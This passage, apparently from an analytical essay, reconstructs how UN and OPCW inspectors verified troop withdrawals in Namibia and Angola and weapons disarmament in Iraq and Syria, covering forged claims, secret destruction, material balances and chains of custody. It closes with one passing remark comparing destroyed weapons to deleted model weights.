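The troops leaving Angola belonged to an ally of the host government, whereas in Namibia South Africa governed the territory its own army was leaving. In 1966 the UN had revoked South Africa's right to rule Namibia, and it considered South Africa's presence illegal, but the 1978 plan still let South Africa run the transition. An Administrator-General appointed by South Africa, Louis Pienaar, would organise the election and remain responsible for the police. The UN Secretary-General's Special Representative, Martti Ahtisaari, would supervise, and he had to be satisfied with each step before the next could begin.

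Ahtisaari led the United Nations Transition Assistance Group (UNTAG). According to the United Nations' history of the mission, Pienaar's opening positions were rarely acceptable and some negotiations were long and difficult, but the two sides always reached a solution.

About 200 military monitors were to watch the ceasefire and the dismantling of South Africa's military presence, with some posted at every base of the South African army and of the local force it had raised. SWAPO's fighters were meant to stay in their own bases in Angola. But governments spent the winter arguing over the mission's cost, and the UN General Assembly did not approve the budget until 1 March. When the ceasefire began on 1 April, most of the monitors had arrived, many without vehicles or radios, but none of the infantry battalions had.

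### April: one side's information

On the evening of 31 March Pienaar told Ahtisaari that heavily armed SWAPO fighters were crossing from Angola. Fighting broke out the next morning. In *True or False Warning?*, Dorn, Pauk and Burton (2013) reconstructed the crisis from UN archives. They found that UNTAG had only 61 monitors in the north-western sector, where almost all the crossings took place, and that its officials knew only South Africa's version of events.

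South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, telephoned Pérez de Cuéllar at noon and said he was authorising troops to leave their bases and guard the border. South African officials claimed that 4,000 to 6,000 guerrillas were ready to invade. Pérez de Cuéllar had no independent evidence to test this claim and reluctantly agreed to a limited release of troops. That same day, six battalions left the bases to which South Africa had confined them.

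On 2 April a UN team interviewed two captured fighters, who said their commanders had told them to avoid combat and set up bases in Namibia, where the UN would take charge of them. The team believed them. SWAPO's leader, Sam Nujoma, denied that anyone had crossed the border, but UN officials found witnesses and tracks showing that at least 1,000 people had. Later estimates put the number at about 1,600. SWAPO had misled the UN about whether its fighters had crossed, and South Africa had misled it about how many were coming and why. By the end of April UNTAG estimated that 312 people on the SWAPO side and 30 in the security forces had died.

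UNTAG could not check the claims at their source because Angola, SWAPO's ally, had refused to let it monitor SWAPO's bases and insisted on doing so itself. Angola did not relent until the last day of the peace talks in April, and then admitted only 28 observers to check the work of its own monitors.

The UN had also mishandled a warning. On 23 March Nujoma had told a senior UN official, Marrack Goulding, that he rejected the plan to keep his fighters in Angola. Goulding had no secure line, so he sent a colonel with a letter to Windhoek, Namibia's capital. The force commander there faxed the details to New York on the Saturday before Easter, and Pérez de Cuéllar did not see them until the following Tuesday.

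Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed on 9 April, at Mount Etjo in central Namibia, that SWAPO's fighters would report to UN assembly points and travel back to Angola under escort. UNTAG could have counted them there. But South African forces stood at the same points and, according to a press report of 13 April in the newspaper archive Papers Past, outnumbered the UN staff by at least two to one. Few fighters came. The others went back by routes the observers were not watching, as soldiers avoiding the checkpoints in Laos had done in 1962.

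South Africa then obtained permission from the other two governments to check for itself, and its forces left their bases again for two weeks, until 13 May, to look for remaining fighters and arms caches. Pérez de Cuéllar would have preferred to keep the troops confined to base. The UN declared the fighters gone in mid-May, but Dorn and colleagues write that this verification was neither exacting nor scientific. Nobody knew how many fighters had been in Namibia to begin with, and most had left unseen. The parties instead agreed that enough of them were back in Angola for the election to go ahead.

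UNTAG's situation report for 7 April placed Cuban infantry and tanks near Namacunde, about fifteen minutes' drive from the Namibian border. Dorn and colleagues think this was a likely reason for South Africa's sudden willingness to negotiate. The evidence is not fully independent, since South African officials were giving the UN reports of the same troop movement. Observers in Angola recorded a net 2,261 Cubans leaving that month. This is compatible with the reports of Cuban tanks near the border, because Cuba did not have to clear the far south until the end of July, and a count at the ports could not show where the remaining troops were.

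### Soldiers in the police

During the April fighting, South Africa remobilised Koevoet, a counterinsurgency unit whose members earned a bounty for each SWAPO fighter they killed. The 1978 settlement required South Africa to dismantle the command of its local military and paramilitary forces, but it left the existing police in charge of law and order. Koevoet was nominally a police unit, so the terms for its exit depended on whether it was treated as a police or a paramilitary force.

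South Africa formed Koevoet after the Security Council had adopted resolution 435, so the settlement documents did not mention the unit, according to Knowledge's online encyclopedia entry *United Nations Commissioner for Namibia*. The *TRC Final Report* of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission nevertheless lists Koevoet's dissolution among the terms of the December 1988 accords. The three-way agreement does not name Koevoet, but it binds South Africa to resolution 435, which would cover the unit if it counted as a paramilitary force, as the UN maintained.

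Koevoet kept patrolling the north in heavily armed convoys of armoured vehicles. In June Ahtisaari protested to Pienaar. On 10 August Zimbabwe asked the Security Council to meet over South Africa's failure to comply with the settlement (United Nations, *Letter dated 10 August 1989 from the Permanent Representative of Zimbabwe*, 1989). On 29 August the Council demanded that South Africa disband Koevoet and dismantle its command structure.

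A count of departing troops would have missed these men. UNTAG needed its own police to monitor the local police, and it increased their number from 500 in May to 1,500 by the end of October. These officers often had to ask for rides from the South West African Police, the force they were monitoring, because their own mine-resistant vehicles arrived late and kept breaking down.

UNTAG also received complaints from residents and sworn statements collected by groups such as the Council of Churches. An observer for the International Commission of Jurists (1989) reported from Windhoek that some Namibians had taken allegations of abuse by the police and security forces to court, where the government challenged a legal centre's freedom to represent them.

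### November: the forged messages

On 1 November, six days before voting began, Botha announced at a press conference that several hundred SWAPO fighters were about to cross the border. He produced what he described as intercepted UN radio messages showing that UNTAG knew and had done nothing. South Africa put its troops on alert, according to Time's *Namibia*.

This time the UN was able to investigate. Its communications specialists examined the messages with South African experts and found that the form, content and style were wrong for UN traffic. According to the Mail & Guardian, Pérez de Cuéllar told reporters that both sets of experts agreed the messages were forgeries. A joint team of UN, South African and Angolan representatives searched the border for footprints, fires and food and found no sign of a build-up. By 4 November Botha had conceded that the messages were a hoax.

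Nobody established who forged them, though Dorn and colleagues suspect opponents of independence inside the South African government. The election went ahead from 7 to 11 November, with a turnout of 97 percent of registered voters. SWAPO won, and South Africa's flag came down on 21 March 1990.

### Did the design make the difference in Angola?

Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar credited the smooth withdrawal to the cooperation of the parties. In his closing report, as the United Nations quotes it, he wrote that UNAVEM I showed what peacekeepers can achieve with "the full cooperation of the parties concerned". He had used almost the same sentence in November 1989, and a Secretary-General has diplomatic reasons to thank member states, but the way the mission worked supports him. Angola and Cuba chose the ports, supplied the list of vacated sites and declared the total, and Angola flew the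 observers around the south. The mission's methods were sensible, but as far as the record shows, neither government tried to cheat, so the methods were never tested against cheating.

Good monitoring design probably still mattered, in a narrower way. Cuba was sending replacement troops throughout the withdrawal, and without a count of both arrivals and departures, South Africa could have presented every arriving ship as a breach. The observers' net figures gave suspicious outsiders better evidence of the withdrawal than Cuba's word.

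The Cuban withdrawal was also easier to verify because the soldiers and their tanks had to cross an ocean to get home, so a few dozen people at four ports and an airport could watch nearly all the likely ways out. SWAPO's fighters were harder to monitor because they could walk across a land border at night.

It is harder to say how much the link between the two exits contributed. The link gave both sides a reason to comply during 1989, but Namibia became independent in March 1990, and more than 14,000 Cubans were still in Angola that autumn. South Africa had no withdrawal left to trade, yet the Cubans still left ahead of schedule. By then the Cold War was ending and the Angolan government was making peace with UNITA, which may have been reason enough for Cuba to leave.

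Angola had both good verification design and cooperation, while Namibia in April had neither, so comparing the two countries cannot separate their effects. Comparing the sizes of the missions does not help either, because UNTAG, the mission in Namibia, also had to supervise an election and monitor a police force.

The two crises within Namibia are a closer comparison. Foreign minister Botha made much the same accusation in April and in November. In April the UN responded by releasing South African troops, and hundreds of people died. In November it showed within days that the accusation was false. The comparison is imperfect, because SWAPO fighters really had crossed the border in April, and by November several false alarms had damaged Botha's credibility. Still, in November the UN had thousands of its own people in the country and could send some to check the border.

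## Iraq's banned weapons and the destruction nobody watched, 1991 to 2004

Unlike Angola, which invited its UN observers, Iraq accepted them in April 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire, after an American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait. The Security Council set the terms in resolution 687, which UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* summarises. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons of mass destruction, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that made them. It then had to give them up for destruction or removal under international supervision.

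The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) took charge of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA of the nuclear programme. Iraqi personnel did much of the physical work while inspectors supervised. Iraq was the host state and also held the weapons. It was to destroy most of them on its own soil, so no officials at a foreign port or in a receiving government could count them again.

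In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared. It still could not prove this when the United States invaded in March 2003.

### Gates, vehicles and papers

In the last week of June 1991, Iraqi troops kept a team of nuclear inspectors out of one site, emptied it of suspect equipment, and then let the team in. On 28 June the inspectors tried to inspect a compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Their acting chief, David Kay, demanded that nothing be moved.

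The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991) reports that the inspectors, while waiting for permission to enter, could see vehicles inside loaded with the objects they had come to find. After some minutes, drivers hurried to the vehicles and left by a southern exit. Kay sent a few people round to photograph the vehicles, and Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras.

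The vehicles were carrying calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. The inspectors kept their photographs, and Iraq later lost the equipment. But although the inspectors had a right of immediate access and were standing at the gate, the Iraqis got the convoy away because they controlled the other exit.

In September another nuclear team found a large collection of papers on Iraq's efforts to build a bomb. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the car park. According to the United Nations chronology, Iraq let them go with the papers after the president of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement. The inspectors therefore needed Iraqi consent to remove the documents they found.

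Iraq continued to use its control of buildings in this way. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks, and what they later found inside was consistent with someone having removed material. In September 1997 a team waiting outside another site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping the ash into a river.

### The summer of 1991

Iraq's declaration was false. In the spring of 1991 a committee of senior officials had decided to hand over part of the arsenal, mainly the less modern weapons, and to hide the rest along with the means of making more. UNSCOM later pieced this policy together and described it in its closing report, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

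The photographs of the convoy disrupted the plan. A 1998 UNSCOM briefing, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), describes what followed. On 30 June, two days after the shots at Fallujah, the government formed a high-level committee under Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz to decide what to do about the hidden material. Iraq declared its nuclear programme on 7 July. UNSCOM understood that the same committee ordered the army to secretly destroy much of the rest.

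Iraq hid more weapons than it declared, according to the totals Butler (1998) gave as UNSCOM's chairman in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*. Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. It had declared 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and kept back 46,000. It had declared no biological weapons.

Soldiers blew up missiles and warheads in the desert and buried the pieces. Foundries melted damaged components into ingots, and gyroscope parts, which help steer a missile, went into rivers and canals. In November 1997 Iraq told the Security Council that it had done all this "entirely unrecorded", as nobody had foreseen a need to prove it. This was not quite true, because in late 1995 Iraq had produced an inventory of the missiles it had blown up. Still, it makes sense that a government trying to hide that the weapons had ever existed would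 avoid records, since a film of the explosions would also have been evidence that it had lied.

Some of the most useful equipment never reached the destruction sites. In July 1991 Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard received a shipment of missile parts and production tools, with orders to hide it at his villa in a Baghdad suburb. It stayed there until March 1992, when the Guard took it away. UNSCOM learned of this from the major and others who had taken part.

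On 19 March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons, Iraq admitted to the secret destruction. The following month it showed inspectors the remains of what it called 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nose cones. Years later Iraq conceded that its men had planted about 25 of the cones. Only 20 of the 45 warheads were chemical, and in 1992 Iraq was not yet ready to admit that the other 25 were biological.

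### 1995

Iraq had nearly persuaded the inspectors by June 1995, when UNSCOM could consider moving the missile and chemical files from disarmament to routine monitoring.

For biological weapons, by contrast, the inspectors had a record from outside Iraq. In late 1994 they discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988. Iraq said it needed the medium for medical diagnosis and supplied supporting documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated". It had also asked health departments to sign false receipts. On 1 July 1995 it acknowledged producing biological agents on a large scale but denied putting them into weapons.

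On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held about 150 crates of documents. Iraq then admitted loading biological agents into bombs and missile warheads and deploying them for use in the 1991 war. It also disclosed much more about its missiles and the nerve agent VX.

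UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. It explained that it had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it demanded documents or physical evidence, and it started to investigate how Iraq had hidden things as well as what it had hidden.

Even the crates at the chicken farm probably held only a selection of Iraq's documents. They contained nothing from the Ministry of Defence, and aerial pictures showed that someone had removed several shipping containers shortly before the inspectors arrived. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a shipment of missile components on its way to Iraq, and UNSCOM found that Iraqi authorities had been buying guidance parts for banned missiles. The inspectors therefore had good reason to distrust Iraq's later statements.

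### Fragments, serial numbers and photographs

UNSCOM now had to reconstruct the events of July 1991 from what was left in the ground. For the imported missiles, it had the great advantage of a starting figure that did not come from Iraq. The Soviet Union had delivered the missiles with numbered engines, and UNSCOM obtained the delivery data and serial numbers. Its teams excavated the declared sites in 1996 and 1997 and sent engine remnants to laboratories. Iraq refused to let the remnants leave the country in November 1996 but gave way in February 1997.

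Interviews were less reliable. Iraq had coached its witnesses, so UNSCOM compared their stories with aerial photographs from the same days. Iraq declared, for instance, that 15 warheads had reached a site called Nibai on the night of 8 July 1991 and that its men had destroyed them there on 9 July. A photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. At Bismayah, where Iraq said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991, inspectors marked the spots with crosses visible from the air and then checked pictures from that month, which showed that nothing had been destroyed there. In August 1997, after giving the wrong date for six years, Iraq changed it to October.

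Some of Iraq's explanations were hard to believe. When fragments of special warheads, the kind built for chemical or biological agents, turned up in a pit that Iraq had not listed, officials said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later, they withdrew that explanation and conceded that the pit was a separate destruction site.

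UNSCOM tried to account for melted and scattered components by weighing them. Iraq had declared the destruction of an estimated 100 tonnes of missile-engine parts at Al Alam, near Tikrit, but inspectors could account for only 12 tonnes. Iraq then said that it had dug up much of the material in 1992 and melted it. UNSCOM estimated that all the declared melting should have produced 200 tonnes of ingots, but it verified only 50. Iraq replied that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals, which was harder still to check.

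Iraq said that ten vehicles had taken the parts to Al Alam in early July 1991, but the photographs showed more than a hundred vehicles there. The photographs alone could not account for the others, Iraq never explained them, and UNSCOM found no papers on their movements, though it did learn that convoys under Special Security control could pass checkpoints without documents.

### The missile account

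UNSCOM used a *material balance*, in which inspectors started with everything Iraq had acquired, subtracted everything it had used or destroyed, and checked whether anything remained. The United Nations' closing report gives the balance for the imported missiles, which were Scuds and longer-range Iraqi modifications of them.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
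| Fired in the Iran-Iraq war, 1980 to 1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Fired in the 1991 war | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors present |
| Destroyed secretly, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remnants from 83 |
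| **Total imported** | **819** | Supplier's delivery data |

In November 1997 UNSCOM stated that 817 of the 819 weapons were "effectively accounted for". That is a remarkable recovery for weapons that soldiers had blown up and buried without witnesses.

UNSCOM's accounting for the missiles is less conclusive than it sounds. Inspectors saw 48 of them destroyed, about 6 percent. For the 686 that Iraq said it had fired or used up, they relied mainly on Iraqi paperwork. If one in a hundred of the reported firings against Iran had been invented, five missiles would have been missing, more than the two that UNSCOM still listed as open. UNSCOM had no particular evidence of invented firings, but it acknowledged that many of its balances depended on accepting Iraq's basic figures.

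No foreign seller could tell inspectors how many missiles Iraq had made itself. The 1995 inventory listed seven, and inspectors who had recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles found no trace of them. Iraq said the seven were training missiles and that it had secretly removed their remains. The remnants of some 50 conventional warheads were also missing, as was any record of the destruction of more than 500 tonnes of propellant. Only the banned missiles could use this propellant, so a hidden store of it would have suggested hidden missiles. The British government told Parliament in February 1999 that Iraq might still have a small number of the banned missiles (Hansard, 1999).

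The accounting for chemical weapons depended even more on documents. In July 1998 an inspector at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document on the use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. According to its figures, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so about 6,000 more should have been left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector on the spot and handed it over only after inspections resumed in late 2002. UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side of the balance.

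### Borrowed eyes and the charge of spying

The photographs that exposed the false dates almost certainly came from a government's intelligence service. The pictures of Nibai and Al Alam date from July, and the U-2 surveillance aircraft supplied by the United States did not start flying over Iraq for UNSCOM until August 1991. Governments also passed on tips about undeclared sites, and a PBS chronology traces UNSCOM's reliance on national intelligence agencies back to 1991.

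This became more dangerous once UNSCOM began to study how Iraq concealed its weapons programs. The evidence pointed to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, units close to the presidency, and from 1996 the inspectors tried to enter their premises. UNSCOM granted that Iraq's sensitivity about these places was "in some ways understandable". To find hidden papers, inspectors had to learn how these units communicated and moved, and that knowledge would also help anyone planning to attack Iraq's leaders.

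On 29 October 1997 Aziz wrote to the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. He gave them a deadline to leave and asked UNSCOM to stop giving cover to the U-2, which he called a "spy plane". The Council condemned the decision the same day. On 13 November Iraq expelled the Americans, and Butler temporarily withdrew most of the other staff.

UNSCOM argued in its defence that the Council's own resolutions obliged member states to give it information, and that it could not find undeclared sites without their help. The false dates at Nibai and Bismayah support this. They also suggest that Iraq objected to aerial surveillance not only on principle but also because it was effective.

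Still, Iraq's complaint had substance. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors had already left Iraq, shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. The Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed many of its people from governments. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after a gap of almost four years. The spying affair was only one cause of that gap, but it made it much easier for Iraq to present refusing access as self-defence.

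### A true statement without proof

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with no host to obstruct it. In 2004 the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed almost all its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, most of them in July. The searchers recovered a small number of old munitions but found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. Charles Duelfer, who led the work, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. His team also judged that Saddam Hussein had never given up his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

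The searchers also found a record that listed all 819 imported missiles by serial number, with the fate of each. UNSCOM had spent years asking for this kind of record, but Iraq had reportedly never shown it to the UN. The Iraq Survey Group believed that officials had prepared it for technical talks in early 1998. Iraq's official account of the secret destruction appears to have come instead from the recollections of more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses. The two sets of figures disagreed, and perhaps officials withheld the better set for that reason.

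The serial numbers accounted for 816 missiles, and an engine swap before a test flight in 1990 explained one more, but two remained unaccounted for. One of those two may have been the source of a nozzle with a partly illegible number that someone saw in the debris in 1992. The nozzle was no longer there when people checked the debris again in 1996.

Iraq's early declarations were false, and inspectors who believed them nearly closed the files too soon. Its later claim that the weapons were gone was broadly true, but Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence for this and kept getting dates and places wrong. In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, which was reasonable because Iraq controlled the information needed to settle the question.

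UNSCOM had a weaker basis for what it inferred from Iraq's failure to answer its questions. It wrote that failure to resolve the main ones would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. But a country that had blown up its weapons without keeping proper records would struggle to answer those questions just as a country with hidden weapons would. The missing answers were therefore poor evidence that the weapons still existed, though they were a good reason not to certify that Iraq had disarmed.

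### Could other observers have closed the account?

More power for the inspectors would probably not have been enough. They could already go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC attributed this authority to Iraq's defeat in war and thought it an unlikely model for later inspections. By the time Iraq admitted the secret destruction in March 1992, much of the evidence was beyond reach. In its review of the VX case, UNMOVIC (2005) found that the destruction had eliminated physical evidence essential for complete verification. It considered it speculation whether earlier disclosure would have resolved the matter. The Project on Defense Alternatives thought that the inspectors' methods may have been unable to resolve some of the remaining doubts, and that other confidence-building measures were needed.

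The best opportunity came before July 1991. Iraq made its first declaration on 18 April, and UNSCOM did not begin a missile inspection until 30 June. Earlier visits might have caught more hidden weapons, but letting Iraq add omitted items to its declaration without penalty might have done more. The committee that met that summer was willing to give up most of the weapons but not to admit having had them. If the terms had allowed such additions for a few months, on condition that Iraq preserved all remains and papers, Iraq might have blown up the same missiles on camera. This would not have exposed the parts in the major's villa, because Iraq wanted to keep them.

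UNSCOM also watched for rebuilding, which reduced the risk from gaps in its account of Iraq's old weapons. A few forgotten shells matter less if inspectors would notice a new factory. Its monitoring system covered more than 300 sites through repeated visits and cameras at some of them, and later included a requirement to report relevant imports. But in 1993 and 1994 Iraq secretly worked on copying missile gyroscopes, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. Iraq apparently did not resume making chemical weapons even during the four years without inspectors, so sanctions may have restrained it more than monitoring did.

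How much inspectors could reconstruct depended heavily on the weapon. UNSCOM could identify 83 of 85 missile engines from scrap because the engines were large, metal and numbered, and a foreign seller had kept a list of the numbers. Shells and drums of nerve agent were harder to trace, as inspectors would find again in Syria. Iraq's biological agents left some traces on warhead fragments, but inspectors couldn't reliably work out from them how much Iraq had made. A deleted file of model weights would leave even less evidence.

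## Syria's chemical weapons, from the 2014 removal to the 2026 discoveries

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons during a civil war, and its own government controlled how they were packed and moved to port. In the first half of 2014, Syrian personnel drove the chemicals to Latakia, on the Mediterranean, where foreign ships took them away. Inspectors verified the destruction of those chemicals outside Syria. They never accepted that Syria's list of its weapons was complete, and in May 2026, under a new government, they found dozens of bombs and rockets that were not on it.

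### The bargain of September 2013

In August 2013, a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, by an American intelligence estimate. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The next month, under pressure from Russia and the United States, it agreed to join the chemical weapons treaty and hand over its stockpile to avert Western air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*.

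On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the treaty, set a timetable, which the UN Security Council endorsed the same day in Resolution 2118. Syria had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and get rid of everything else by the middle of 2014. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024), the two decisions also gave inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any place in Syria. This right of access was much stronger than the one in the treaty's ordinary challenge inspections.

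The first 19 staff arrived on 1 October, and some of them helped Syrian officials prepare the declaration that the OPCW would then have to check. The OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission on 16 October to run the work. Syria filed its declaration a week later, four days before the deadline. The declaration listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

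In *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, Trapp (2015) reconstructed the operation from documents and staff interviews. The OPCW commissioned his review and commented on it before he finished, so it is largely the inspectors' own account.

### From depot to ship

The removal plan of December 2013 made Syria responsible for packing all the chemicals and transporting them from 12 storage sites to the port. Russia, the United States and China were to provide the packing materials and transport equipment, and Syrian officials took a packing course in Beirut. Custody passed at the quay to Danish and Norwegian cargo ships, escorted by vessels from seven countries. The OPCW verified the process with as few people in Syria as possible, sending in teams only when needed.

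The first consignment came from two of the sites. It reached Latakia on 7 January 2014 and left on a Danish ship the same day, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria. The table, based on Trapp's account, shows the route for the most dangerous chemicals, such as mustard agent.

| Stage | Who had the chemicals | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage site | Syrian personnel | Initial inspection; for the first consignment, oversight of packing and loading on 5 and 6 January |
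| Road to Latakia | Syrian personnel | Movement reports |
| Quay at Latakia | Syrian personnel, until loading | Verification on arrival; random screening of the chemicals; loading documents |
| Voyage to Italy | Danish crew | Unloading documents; inspectors at the Italian port |
| Destruction at sea | Crew of the American ship *Cape Ray* | Inspectors on board; laboratory samples |

Inspectors took no samples for laboratory analysis at the depots. They first tested the chemicals on the quay, where they screened only a random selection, using a portable instrument that identifies a substance by how it scatters laser light. They sampled the chemicals properly once these had reached the destruction sites.

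The chain of custody was weakest on the road. Trapp mentions "significant efforts" to maintain it but does not describe any seals or tracking devices on the containers. If Syrian personnel had taken a drum off a lorry, the count at the port would have fallen short of the inventory. If they had swapped the contents instead, the random screening might have missed it, but the later laboratory analysis would probably have caught it. The inspectors would have had to wait for that result, because the *Cape Ray* did not start work until 9 July, six months after the first consignment left Syria.

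Trapp concluded that the combined records gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any material. This is convincing for the declared chemicals because the evidence also came from outside Syria. Foreign crews, port inspectors and destruction plants in several countries all handled the same cargo, and a large shortfall would have been hard to hide from all of them.

### Sites that inspectors could not reach

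Fighting kept inspectors from reaching some sites, so the OPCW used tamper-proof video cameras with GPS for the first time to check them. Trapp does not say who carried the cameras in, but it was probably Syrian government personnel, which would mean the inspected party filmed its own sites.

A GPS record makes it hard to pass off film of one building as film of another, and tamper-proofing protects the recording from later editing. But the person holding the camera could have emptied the building beforehand and, unless inspectors direct the route, chooses what to film. Such film is good evidence on a narrow question, such as whether a declared workshop is in ruins, but it cannot reveal a store that the host has never mentioned. Trapp judged the method acceptable for places that inspectors could not enter.

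The OPCW also relaxed its usual practice of keeping inspectors on site throughout a destruction operation. In some cases it relied on remote monitoring and reviewed recordings and documents instead. Syria reported on 18 November 2013 that it had destroyed all its unfilled munitions. Inspectors had verified the destruction of just over 60 percent of them by then and needed until the end of December to verify the rest.

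After the removal, the OPCW installed remote monitoring equipment at four underground production sites to confirm that the tunnels stayed closed. The equipment worked much like a tamper-evident seal, letting the OPCW monitor a site without keeping an inspector at the entrance.

### The missed dates

Syria moved the chemicals slowly at first. After the 7 January shipment, it made two more small ones, on 27 January and 10 February. On 14 February, Syria proposed finishing at the end of May. A planning group at the OPCW thought 31 March was possible, and Syria then offered 13 April.

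Trapp records that 49.3 percent of the chemicals due for removal had left Syria by 27 March. Syria missed the 31 March target for destroying the most dangerous chemicals, and security concerns halted convoys until 4 April. Three weeks after the convoys resumed, the share removed had reached 92 percent.

That burst of activity suggests that Syria could have moved faster earlier, though it does not prove that the government was stalling. The last 8 percent, roughly 100 tonnes, was at one site that Syria said it could not reach. By 23 May inspectors had verified that the other 11 storage sites were empty. A week earlier, the government had flown packing material to the remaining site by chartered aircraft. The roads were also dangerous. On 27 May attackers struck the convoy of another OPCW team, which was investigating the use of chlorine in rebel-held territory.

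The delay also disrupted the shipping. The Norwegian ship *Taiko* sailed on 5 June without its full cargo. The twentieth and final movement to Latakia took place on 22 and 23 June, and the Danish ship *Ark Futura* left with what remained.

The deadline for destroying the whole programme was 30 June. The *Cape Ray* finished destroying the mustard agent and a main ingredient of the nerve agent sarin on 18 August. Plants on land took much longer to destroy the less dangerous chemicals, partly because some cylinders had corroded.

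Ahmet Üzümcü, the head of the OPCW, announced on 23 June that "an entire arsenal" had never before left a country during a civil war. His spokesman, Michael Luhan, was more careful, telling the news site Syria Deeply that inspectors had found discrepancies in Syria's declaration while checking the chemicals for removal. A team had already made a couple of visits to resolve them and was due to make a third and final one, but by November 2015 it had made twelve.

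### A declaration that kept changing

Syria had begun amending its declaration within a month. In November 2013 it raised the declared number of munitions to about 1,260. It amended the declaration again in March 2014 and had to clarify that amendment in April with exact quantities of chemicals. In July, three weeks after the last shipment, it added a factory in an area outside government control for making ricin, a poison from castor beans.

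Some early corrections were to be expected, because officials had only weeks during a war to describe a programme that went back more than 40 years. But the changes continued long afterwards. By September 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times because of what investigators had discovered, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria, like Iraq in the 1990s, tended to correct its list after inspectors had found an error. An honest but disorganised government would probably have found more of the mistakes itself.

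The OPCW's routine procedures were little help with this problem, because they start from a state's declaration and check whether it is true. In April 2014 the OPCW therefore began the visits that led to the Declaration Assessment Team, whose members interviewed Syrian weapons officials, visited sites and took samples. Trapp writes that the team should ideally have started at the beginning, but that removing the chemicals took priority.

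Over the next decade the OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria and settled seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria might never have declared some of these weapons. It had declared others but left inspectors no way to verify what had happened to them. Even a truthful government might have struggled to prove what had happened to the declared weapons, but the OPCW could not simply take Syria's word.

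Evidence that Syria had used chemical weapons gave a stronger reason for doubt. OPCW investigators and an earlier joint body with the UN found that the Syrian armed forces had used them in nine instances. Fernando Arias, then director-general, said in the OPCW statement that a state can only use chemical weapons if it possesses them. A complete list of military stocks might not have prevented the attacks that involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical, but the air force had also used sarin.

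The inspectors' right to go anywhere was less useful because the government still decided who entered the country. Trapp found that even in the cooperative early period, Syria gave only a limited number of staff the multiple-entry visas that the treaty requires, and for only six months. It later refused entry to one of the lead experts on the declaration and to the team that identified the users of chemical weapons. The OPCW cut its presence and spending in Syria by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2023, and from 2022 had no permanent staff there.

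In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to answer the open questions. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's privileges, including its right to vote. According to Al-Bab, the government then became even less cooperative.

Shortly before Assad's fall, and more than ten years after the last ship left, Arias told the member states that the file "still cannot be closed" (Arab News, *Syria's 'large quantities' of toxic arms serious concern*).

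### What inspectors found after Assad

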